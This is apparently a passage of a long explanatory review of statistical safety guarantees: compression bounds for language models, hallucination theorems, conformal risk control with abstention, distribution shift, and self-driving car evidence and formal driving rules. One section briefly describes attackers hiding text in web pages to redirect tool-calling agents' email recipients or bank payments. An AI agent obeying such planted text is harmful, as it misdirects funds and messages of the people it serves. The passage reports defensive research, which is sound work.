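Another advantage of a training-set bound is that developers can try as many versions as they like on the same data. Reusing a held-out test invalidates the simple formula, but the correction is small if the developer fixes all the versions before looking at the test data. Picking the best of 1,000 models on the same 10,000 prompts raises the margin from 1.2 points to 2.2.

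The compression bound helps to explain why the model generalises, whereas a held-out test shows only that it works on new cases. The mathematics update contains one bit for every 59 training prompts, so it can't be a list of memorised answers. Whatever it changed in the model has to be simple enough to apply to many problems.

This explanation applies to the student. The teacher had far more room to memorise, and the proof does not show how much it did. Still, the student recovered most of the teacher's accuracy from under a kilobyte, which suggests that most of what the teacher learned from RLVR was simple too. This is useful evidence in the dispute over whether RLVR generalises, but a developer who only wants to know a model's accuracy is better off running the test.

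### Bounds for models that nobody compressed

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee covers a specially compressed model. Two other papers from 2026 avoid this restriction, and both also show how strong a held-out test is.

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) leave the language model unchanged and measure the complexity of its internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses this activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The complexity penalty in their bound depends on how many dictionary features the model uses across a body of text. Error is measured in bits per token, and lower is better. For GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, they proved a bound of 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. For Google's Gemma-2B, the bound was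 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. The measured errors were about 7.4 bits for GPT-2 Small and 6.4 for Gemma-2B.

Most of the difference comes from the complexity penalty, which is 6.5 to 7 bits. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly to the same 70,000 test sequences, would add less than a tenth of a bit. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct test is tighter, and defend their bound as an explanation linking generalisation to compact internal representations. But the explanation is weaker than Zhu and colleagues', since GPT-2 used 24,399 of the dictionary's 24,576 features. The method also needs held-out data, so it lacks the advantage of leaving all the data for training.

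In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) use a second, simpler model as a stand-in. Whenever the original model makes a mistake, either the stand-in makes one too or the two models disagree, so the original's error rate is at most the stand-in's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. A compression bound or another method gives an upper limit on the stand-in's error rate, and the researchers can estimate the disagreement rate from unlabelled data, which is usually much cheaper than labelled data.

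They tested this on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). The table gives upper bounds on the original model's error rate, at 99 per cent confidence. The two older methods in the table estimate complexity from the size of the weights or from a partition of the possible inputs.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error, for comparison | 0.5% | 5.8% |
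| Older bound from the size of the weights | 310 million % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Older bound from a partition of the inputs | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Stand-in with a compression bound | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Stand-in with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Stand-in with a held-out test | 1.8% | 17.4% |

Training the stand-in on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest gives the best result in both columns. The method's most practical use may be comparing two versions of one model. For language models that sort product reviews into positive and negative, Bazinet and colleagues proved that versions with weights rounded to 4 bits would classify only about 2 per cent of new reviews differently from the originals. A company that wants to replace a model with a cheaper copy could use a bound like that.

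### Where the guarantee stops

Zhu and colleagues name two main limits. The guarantee covers only new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and it excludes environments that change over time, such as live online tools. To cover a different source, they need labelled examples from it, and the proof then amounts to a held-out test.

Even "the same source" is hard to define here. The programming collection combines two public datasets, and the general-knowledge collection mixes medical exams, legal questions, school science and other subjects. The bound covers new examples drawn from these particular mixtures, and no group of users is likely to send requests in the same mix. A company that trained on a random sample of its own customers' requests would have a more relevant bound.

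The proof also requires the base model to be independent of the training prompts. Some of the general-knowledge questions had been public for years before Alibaba released Qwen3.5. If the base model's original training data included them, it could have memorised their answers without adding to the bits counted in the bound, and the bound would be too optimistic for new questions. A held-out test drawn from the same public collections would have the same problem.

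The second limit is size. Companies deploy models that are often a hundred or more times larger, including a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, and nobody has shown that an update to a model that large can be compressed this far without losing too much accuracy.

The bound's imprecision is a further obstacle to using it for safety. Reducing the main penalty for the mathematics update to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 2.7 billion training prompts. Madras and colleagues use a version of the bound that tightens faster when training errors are rare. With that version, about 11 million prompts would be enough, but only if the model made no mistakes on them.

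The theorem applies to any score with a fixed range, so in principle a developer could use it to bound the rate of harmful answers, but the four experiments bounded only the rate of answers that pass an automatic check. In the programming task, code that passes its unit tests counts as a success even if it contains a security hole that the tests don't check for.

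## Controlling error by letting the model abstain

A developer whose model makes too many mistakes can try to improve it or let it decline the questions whose answers it has the least confidence in. Improving the model won't remove every mistake, because some facts are so rare in the training text that any model has to guess them.

### Facts that appear only once in training

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The usual example is a training text that gives many people's birthdays. Suppose 20 per cent of these statements are about someone whose birthday appears only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical rule, the share of items that appear exactly once in a large sample is about the same as the chance that the next item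 is new. So about 20 per cent of further birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. For these people the model can only guess among 365 dates, so its error rate on birthdays will be at least about 20 per cent.

The argument holds only if the facts are arbitrary, so that nothing else in the text hints at the answer, and new questions come from the same source as the training text. The proofs also cover models that can decline to answer, provided they are calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities they assign to statements match how often such statements occur. The bound weakens as calibration gets worse.

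These assumptions leave out a lot. Capital cities appear in the training text thousands of times, and arithmetic follows rules. A chatbot with a search engine can look up a birthday. Further training can also teach a model to say "I don't know", but the model then loses the calibration that the theorem requires. Kalai and colleagues accept this last point and say that hallucination is avoidable, because a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and declines everything else never hallucinates. The theorem also doesn't give an error rate for any particular product, because the same fact can be worded in many ways, which makes it hard to count the facts that appear only once in a real training set. It does show that a model that always answers will sometimes be wrong, however good its training.

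Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for discouraging abstention. Most give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They propose stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model has a better than 90 per cent chance of being right. This works only if the model can judge its own chances. If it can't, the developer has to find the right cut-off from data.

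### Setting a threshold with 19 questions

Conformal risk control uses abstention to control error in any model that attaches a confidence score to its answers. The developer chooses a target error rate, and the method finds a confidence threshold below which the model should decline to answer. *CARE* (2026) applies the method to medical summaries and restates the underlying theorem by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

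Suppose the target is 10 per cent, and the developer has 19 questions with known answers that were not used in training. She runs the model on all of them and records each confidence score and whether the answer was right. Then, for each of several thresholds, she counts the wrong answers the model would have given, adds one, and divides by 20.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (Wrong + 1) / 20 |
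|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 13 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 16 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 4 | 25% |

She picks 0.7, the lowest threshold at which the last column is within the target. The theorem then guarantees that the chance that the model answers the next question wrongly is at most 10 per cent.

To see why, imagine somebody who already knows the outcome of the next question as well as the other 19. That person could pick the lowest threshold that allows at most two wrong answers, which is 10 per cent of 20. This ideal threshold depends only on the 20 questions, not on their order. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next question is equally likely to be any of the 20, so the chance that the model answers it wrongly is at most 2/20. The developer doesn't know the next outcome, so she assumes the worst and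 adds one mistake to her count. Her threshold is therefore never lower than the ideal one, and because raising a threshold never adds wrong answers, the 2/20 limit holds for her threshold too.

If the next question comes from a harder source than the others, the model is more likely to get it wrong, and the proof fails at that step.

The added 1 also limits how strict the target can be. With 19 questions, even a perfect record gives 1/20, so the developer can't promise a rate below 5 per cent. A target of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 questions.

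The 10 per cent is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. In the example the model answers about two thirds of them, so up to 15 per cent of the answers that users see could be wrong. Other versions of the method control the error rate among answered questions. They usually start from a strict threshold, calculate an upper bound on that rate, and lower the threshold until the bound exceeds the target. These versions need more data. With a 10 per cent target, 90 per cent confidence and the version of Hoeffding's inequality common in this work, even a threshold that produces no mistakes needs 150 answered cases to pass, compared with 22 under the exact calculation behind the 3/n rule.

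### How much a model has to decline

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) starts with a more basic question, which is whether any threshold can meet the target. Let μ be the model's average loss when it answers everything, α the target for the answers it gives, and M the largest possible loss on one input. If the model answers a share p of inputs, those answers contribute at most αp to the average loss. The declined inputs would have contributed at most M(1 − p). Together they have to account for μ, so μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), and rearranging gives

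share declined ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

Suppose a model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the target is an error rate of 5 per cent on the questions it answers, and every mistake counts as a loss of 1. The model has to decline at least 0.15/0.95, or about 16 per cent, of inputs. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get 200 wrong. If it declines 158 of those and nothing else, it gives 842 answers, of which 42, or 5 per cent, are wrong. If the loss from a single mistake can't exceed 0.5 but the average loss is still 0.2, the minimum rises to 33 per cent, because each declined input removes less loss.

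Reaching the floor requires a confidence score that ranks the worst failures below all other answers. If the score is no better than chance, the remaining answers would be as bad as before, and the model could meet the target only by always abstaining.

Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The table gives the average loss on six of the datasets for the five smaller models, and the floor for a 10 per cent target.

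| Task | Average loss | Minimum share declined |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields into a fixed format (JSON) | 3.3% | 0% |
| Humanities exam questions (MMLU) | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Science exam questions (MMLU) | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Questions typed into a search engine (NQ Open) | 80.4% | 78.2% |

The models' average confidence was between 74 and 97 per cent, and they were most overconfident on the tasks where they did worst. The best general confidence score came from asking the same question several times and measuring how well the answers agreed. On the trivia questions, a right answer got a higher score than a wrong one about 82 per cent of the time. Scores based on the models' word probabilities were close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on most of the other tasks.

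The best method could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target error rate, with targets of up to 20 per cent. None of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data, and over five random splits of the data only 1 in 409 did.

These models are small by current standards. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so their floors are lower, and a model whose average loss is already below the target may not need to decline anything. But the formula will still apply to tasks that are hard for stronger models. It also assigns no penalty to declining, which is reasonable for trivia but much less so when a nurse is waiting for an answer about a drug.

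### Fourteen failures in sixteen transfers

Kotte then deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, such as moving from common trivia questions to search-engine questions. The error rate among answered inputs exceeded the 10 per cent target in 14 of 16 runs. The new datasets were hard, with average losses between 40 and 84 per cent, so the floor on abstention ranged from a third to four fifths of inputs. The thresholds had been set on other data and did not make the models decline that many.

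Kotte also tried adjusting the threshold after every answer, with seven different step sizes, but this failed in 14 of 16 runs too. That result needs some caution, because the update rule as printed lowers the threshold after a mistake, which would make the model answer more often. The printed rule may be a misprint. The failure of the fixed thresholds doesn't depend on this rule.

A third method, a monitor that saw the true outcome of every input, including those the model declined, had no violations in the 16 runs. It works like a gambler who bets, at each threshold, that the error rate is below the target. If the error rate is at or above the target, the bets lose or break even on average, and the chance that the gambler's money ever grows tenfold is at most one in ten. The monitor therefore releases answers only once the money at some threshold has grown enough. With a 10 per cent target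 and a typical stake, each right answer multiplies the money by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55, so it takes 48 right answers in a row for the money to grow tenfold.

The monitor avoided violations by abstaining whenever it lacked evidence. On easier data, separate from the 16 failed transfers, it was still useful, answering 65 to 97 per cent of inputs.

Kotte proves that a monitor of this kind needs the outcomes of all inputs. If it receives only the outcomes of answered inputs, and the source can change in any way, then any method that ever answers can be forced to break its target. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that, in a fixed population, outcomes on selected cases alone are compatible with a range of risks for the whole population. In many uses, finding the true outcome of every input would mean having a person answer every question, which removes most of the reason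 for using a model. The monitor is more practical where the truth arrives later anyway, as with a forecast, or where software can easily check the answer.

### Groups that do worse than the average

Even without a distribution shift, a model can meet the guarantee while failing badly on some inputs, because the guarantee is an average over all inputs. Three experiments from 2026 measured how severe these failures are.

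Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, sorted school science questions into easy, medium and hard. They set a single abstention threshold for a target error rate of 10 per cent on an equal mix of the three levels, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. For the model Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the target in 47 per cent of trials. With a separate threshold for each level, it never did.

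Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31 per cent of trials. It also failed in 11 per cent of trials with no shift, more than the 5 per cent it was supposed to allow. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but the bound they used is valid at any sample size. A more likely explanation is that they picked the most permissive of 100 thresholds without correcting for the search, and that random variation in the test questions added some failures.

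With the full method, which also guarantees that all groups meet the target simultaneously, Qwen3-4B answered 48 per cent of questions, down from 85 per cent. Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence scores were poor, answered 8 per cent, down from 29 per cent.

A group can also be a kind of action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that call software tools, for example to send an email or pay an invoice. An attacker can hide text in a web page to change what the agent does. This matters little if it affects only the body of an email, but a changed recipient or bank account can do serious harm. Such destination fields made up about 12 per cent of all fields in the tests. If a guarantee allows violations in 1 per cent of all fields, and every violation is in a destination field, about 8 per cent of destinations can be wrong. In one benchmark, a method that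 controlled the average kept violations to 2.9 per cent of all fields but let through every attacked destination.

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of field fixed this, keeping violations in destination fields between 0 and 0.3 per cent against a 1 per cent target. But each threshold needs enough examples of its kind of field. Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in any calibration set, so the strictest possible target for them was 1/23, or 4.3 per cent. A 1 per cent target would need 99 examples. Rahman and colleagues' answer is to pool rare kinds of field with other high-risk ones, but this brings back some of the averaging for the rare, dangerous cases that most need their own guarantee.

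In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026), Sharma and Dutta found the most extreme gap. They used conformal prediction, the older method from which conformal risk control developed. It returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and calibrates the size of the set so that it contains the right answer with a chosen probability. They calibrated three image-recognition models on photographs, with a target of 90 per cent, and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. The sets contained the right answer about 86 per cent of the time overall, but less than 70 per cent of the time for 10 to 12 per cent of the kinds of object, and never for the worst.

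Raising the target to 99.9 per cent didn't solve the problem. For its worst kind of object, one of the models still produced sets that included the right answer only 31 per cent of the time, although its sets now contained 453 of the 1,000 possible answers on average. The researchers also couldn't predict from the photographs which kinds of object would fail. Only labelled sketches of every kind of object helped much, raising the worst figure to 75 per cent. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without labels from the new source, no method can guarantee useful sets for every class unless it assumes something about how the right answers relate to the inputs in that source.

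### When another model supplies the labels

Labels from people are expensive, so developers often have a second model judge the answers. The resulting guarantee only limits how often the judge marks an answer wrong. Suppose a model is wrong 8 per cent of the time and the judge detects only half of its mistakes. The measured error rate will be about 4 per cent, so the model can pass a test with a 5 per cent target. More data makes this false pass more likely, because the measured rate gets closer to 4 per cent.

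Random errors in the labels are less harmful. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5 per cent of their calibration labels at random, the model answered 57 per cent of questions instead of 85, and the error rate fell. Most of the answers were right, so most of the flips marked right answers as wrong. A judge that shares the model's blind spots makes the opposite error, marking wrong answers as right.

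*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 conference paper, also notes that inferred feedback and learned evaluators can introduce dependencies into the data that the proofs assume are absent, so that a system appears certified while it still breaks its safety constraints. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) constructs an extreme example in a different field, the search for the best of several candidate designs. In this example, which has two candidates and no measurement noise, a procedure that counts a model's predictions as real results certifies the worse candidate with probability one, without running any experiments. As predictions accumulate, the procedure's margin of error shrinks around the wrong value. The paper also proves that the guarantee still holds if the predictions only help to decide which experiments to run and the certificate uses only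 real results.

Developers can also correct for the judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) has people label a small sample, uses it to estimate how often the judge catches real errors and how often it raises false alarms, and then adjusts the judge's result on a much larger sample. In the example above, knowing that the judge catches half of all mistakes and raises no false alarms would let developers correct the measured 4 per cent to 8. The adjusted figure can only be as accurate as the two estimates from the small sample, and it assumes that the judge is as reliable on new cases as it was on that sample.

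### Repairs for a changing source

How much damage a shift can do depends on its size. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, give a bound for a method that can put more weight on some calibration cases than on others:

P(violation on a new prompt) ≤ α + 2 × Σ pₛ dₛ.

Here pₛ is the weight on calibration case s, and the weights add up to 1. The distance dₛ, known as total variation, ranges from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference, across all events involving the risk scores, between an event's probability for case s and its probability for the new prompt. With a 5 per cent target and a distance of 0.1 for every case, the violation rate could be as high as 25 per cent.

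The added term comes from the step in the proof that used exchangeability. In the example with 19 questions, swapping the new question with any of the others changed no probabilities. After a shift, a swap can change a probability by up to 2dₛ. Calculating these distances requires knowing the outcomes of the new prompts, so Opoku and Banahene present the bound as a description of how the penalty grows rather than as a certificate.

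The formula suggests fixing this by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new prompts. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones and uses it to set the weights. The paper tests 16 models on 272 pairs of exam subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model and made the answer sets slightly larger, but some pairs remained below the 90 per cent target. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights continually as prompts change. It proves an asymptotic guarantee that the gap between the actual rate of false statements and the target shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds and calibration cases grows.

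Reweighting needs only prompts from the new source, not labels, but the developer has to assume that similar-looking prompts carry a similar risk of error. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" looks the same after an election brings in a new prime minister, so the weights would not change, but a model trained before the election will now get it wrong.

The weights also have to be accurate. A model can satisfy an error guarantee by declining almost every input, so *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also requires a guarantee that the model will answer at least a stated share of inputs. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method could certify both guarantees in 583 when it was given the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was wrong. On a real transfer, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories,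 the method did not issue a certificate.

Online recalibration drops the assumptions about the source. After each case, the system learns the true outcome, then tightens its threshold slightly if there was a violation or loosens it slightly if there wasn't. Opoku and Banahene prove that the long-run violation rate approaches the target for any sequence of cases. With a 10 per cent target and a step size of 0.01, the rate is within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 1 point after 10,000. The result holds for any weights, and in their experiments weighting by similarity did not consistently outperform simpler online methods.

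The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a month with many errors followed by a month of needless caution can still meet the target. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, but not when an error is irreversible. The method also depends on timely and truthful feedback, which few chatbot users provide.

The most dependable repair is to label new cases and set the threshold again, which requires only that the source stays the same for a while afterwards. Salem and colleagues measured how many labels this takes when Llama-3.1-8B moves from a hard set of exam questions to the school science questions. With 25 new labels, the method couldn't certify any threshold, so the model answered nothing. With 100 it answered 56 per cent of questions, and with 500 it answered 70 per cent, about as many as if the developer had calibrated on the science questions from the start. With the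 old threshold it answered 29 per cent, and with reweighting 38 per cent.

Collecting a few hundred labels is little work if the source changes once a year, but small changes to the product count too. When Salem and colleagues kept the same questions but changed the prompt to ask Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the model's error rate under the old threshold rose from 7 to 20 per cent. A new threshold brought the error rate down to just under 7 per cent, but the model then answered only 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 87 per cent under the original prompt.

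## Test miles and formal driving rules for self-driving cars

After changing a chatbot's prompt, a developer can restore its error guarantee with a few hundred newly labelled questions. Self-driving cars are much harder to retest, because the failure that matters most is a death, and deaths are rare even with human drivers. Developers can count crashes over a very long distance, or they can try to prove that a car following certain rules will not cause a crash.

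### 272 million miles without a death

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 1.10 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven in 2025 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher.

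In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. The table also gives the distances for two harder questions, and for injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths.

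| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before release, how safe self-driving cars are in terms of deaths and injuries. The required distance also increases as the US death rate falls. The rate fell from 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025, which raised the distance from 217 million miles to 272 million.

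The problem is older than self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the reliability people require of the most critical software is often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that the immediate trigger for this argument was a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Showing this by testing would require running a single machine for about 340,000 years without a failure. Shorter tests are surprisingly weak evidence about the future. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, a year without a failure implies only a 50% chance of getting through the next year without one.

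*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, objects to Kalra and Paddock that in practice nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. It suggests asking how much the driving adds to the evidence that developers already have. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and think that otherwise it is twice the human rate. About 36 million miles without a death would then raise their confidence to 95 per cent. This is fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock require only because the engineers start out 90 per cent sure, and that initial confidence needs its own justification.

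### Waymo's record on injuries and deaths

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven far enough to answer some of these questions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or worse.

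*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, from the news site tucson.com, gives separate figures for Phoenix up to the end of 2025. Waymo's cars had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 1.98 for human drivers. Over 68.6 million miles, that is about 40 crashes instead of 136, a difference too large to be luck.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, found something similar. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* gives a reduction of 81 per cent for crashes with injuries, very close to Waymo's own figure.

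The comparison still favours Waymo in some ways. Its cars stayed off highways during the IIHS study, and half of their crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent for human drivers. The human average includes drunk and tired drivers. It also includes old cars, and critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) suspect that much of the difference comes from automatic emergency braking. These factors probably explain part of the gap, but their effects would have to be very large to account for an injury rate more than five times lower.

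The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Infobae gives the distance as 271 million miles, over which the average US death rate would produce about three deaths. With no deaths, Waymo would have almost exactly reached the 272 million miles needed to show that its rate is below the human average. But there was at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car struck them. Counting that death, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human average of 1.10. The count of deaths can't yet show that Waymo's true rate is lower than the human one, though the large drop in serious injuries makes that likely.

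### New software and new roads

Waymo's record combines many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the constant changes make it hard to draw definitive conclusions. The whole fleet had not driven 272 million miles by June, so no single version can have driven that far.

Injury crash rates are easier to check. If a new version is as safe as Waymo's cars have been on average in Phoenix, a test of about 4 million miles has an 80% chance of showing that it causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers there. A large fleet could repeat this test after every major update.

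New roads are a separate problem. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July after making changes. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

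Waymo says that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have affected the 82 per cent figure even if they had happened before June. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, criticises company dashboards for this reason, arguing that their totals can understate unusual situations and minor incidents.

Waymo's figures may well be correct for the streets and software that produced them, despite the suspension. But the suspension shows that a good average guarantees little about a rare situation. The cars also kept entering construction zones after the changes in May, so a developer can't assume that an update has fixed the problem it was meant to fix.

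### A formula for a safe distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, wanted to replace most of the test miles with a proof. Their target was at most one death in a billion hours of driving, and they estimated that testing for it would take 30 billion miles. (At 95 per cent confidence it would take about 90 billion.) Any change to the planning software would mean starting the testing again. They also rejected simulation as a substitute, because a new version of the software might do something odd that confuses real drivers but not simulated ones.

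Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules about distance and braking. The simplest rule is for one car following another in a single lane. The gap between them has to be at least

v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B.

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes t seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

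Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. In the worst case, the rear car covers about 15 metres before it responds and another 120 metres while braking. The front car stops in about 56 metres. The safe gap is the difference, about 79 metres.

If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car has half a second to respond and then must brake until the gap is safe again. The proof that it never hits the front car starts while the gap is safe, when no crash can happen. At the moment the gap stops being safe, it is still just long enough for the rear car to stop, even if the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows for. So the rear car either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies from there.

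RSS has further rules for changing lanes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be no collisions if everyone on the road follows all the rules. A single RSS car among ordinary drivers is guaranteed only not to cause a crash, and others may still crash into it. The death of the motorcyclist who hit the Waymo car counts against Waymo in a tally of test miles, but under RSS the motorcyclist would normally be responsible.

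*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the original paper did not state its rules in formal logic, so their consequences could not be derived logically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) stated the rules for movement along the lane in formal logic and used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that they prevent collisions. The method also turns the verified model into working code that the proof still covers.

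### What the distance rule assumes

The safe gap depends heavily on the assumptions about braking. If the rear car could brake as hard as the front one, 19 metres would be enough in the example above. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 135 metres. The proof no longer applies if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, or if the road is icier than assumed and the rear car can't brake as hard as b.

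Larger margins cover more cases but make the car harder to use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that highway drivers commonly leave much less than 45 metres at this speed, so other cars would keep moving into a 79-metre gap. They want regulators to choose the numbers, because the choice determines which dangers a car is allowed to ignore.

The assumptions about pedestrians work similarly. A car with a green light may assume that someone waiting on the pavement will stay there. If that person steps out too late for the car to stop, the pedestrian is responsible under RSS, and a death would not contradict the theorem.

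### Three sensors instead of a billion hours

The proof also assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want dangerous perception mistakes to occur less than once in a billion hours. Checking this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They instead propose using three independently built subsystems, for example one with cameras, one with radar and one with lidar (which measures distance with laser light). If the subsystems disagree about whether a situation is dangerous, the car follows the majority.

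A subsystem can miss a real danger or report one that doesn't exist. Let p be the highest probability, per hour, that any subsystem makes either kind of mistake, and let c be how many times more often two of them fail together than they would by chance. Then

P(the majority makes a dangerous mistake) ≤ 6cp².

The 6 is three possible pairs of subsystems times two kinds of mistake. If the failures are independent, c is 1, and each subsystem is allowed to make each kind of mistake about once in 77,000 hours. About 230,000 hours without a mistake would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. This fits the paper's estimate that roughly 100,000 hours of testing could replace a billion.

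But testing each subsystem separately does not measure c. If 1 per cent of each subsystem's mistakes coincided with the same mistake by another, the majority could be wrong about 770 times as often as the target allows. In 230,000 hours each subsystem would make only about three mistakes of each kind, so the testers would probably see no coincidences. Measuring these joint failures directly would require most of the driving that the method was supposed to avoid.

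Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend their assumption with physical reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in fog, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect fewer shared failures than among language models voting on the same question, but they don't cover failures unrelated to physics. For example, all three subsystems could detect an unusual vehicle and misjudge how it will move, or detect every cone around a construction site without recognising that the lane is closed.

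The test data come from recordings of human drivers, and the argument depends on a self-driving car meeting almost the same scenes. If it does, developers can reuse the recordings after every update. But a car that drives differently from people may end up in situations that the recordings rarely contain.

### Proofs that allow for perception errors

A more flexible approach is to prove that the car is safe as long as its perception errors stay within a stated limit. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes how Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois does this. The researchers first assume that the vehicle perceives the world perfectly and that its control system is then safe. Next, they work out how much perception error the control system can tolerate, a limit they call a perception contract. Finally, they test the neural network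 that interprets the camera images and calculate a statistical guarantee of how reliably its errors stay within this limit.

The distance rule shows how a contract could work. If the car never overestimates a gap by more than 10 per cent, keeping a measured gap of 87 metres guarantees a real gap of at least 79 metres. The proof doesn't depend on how the network estimates distance.

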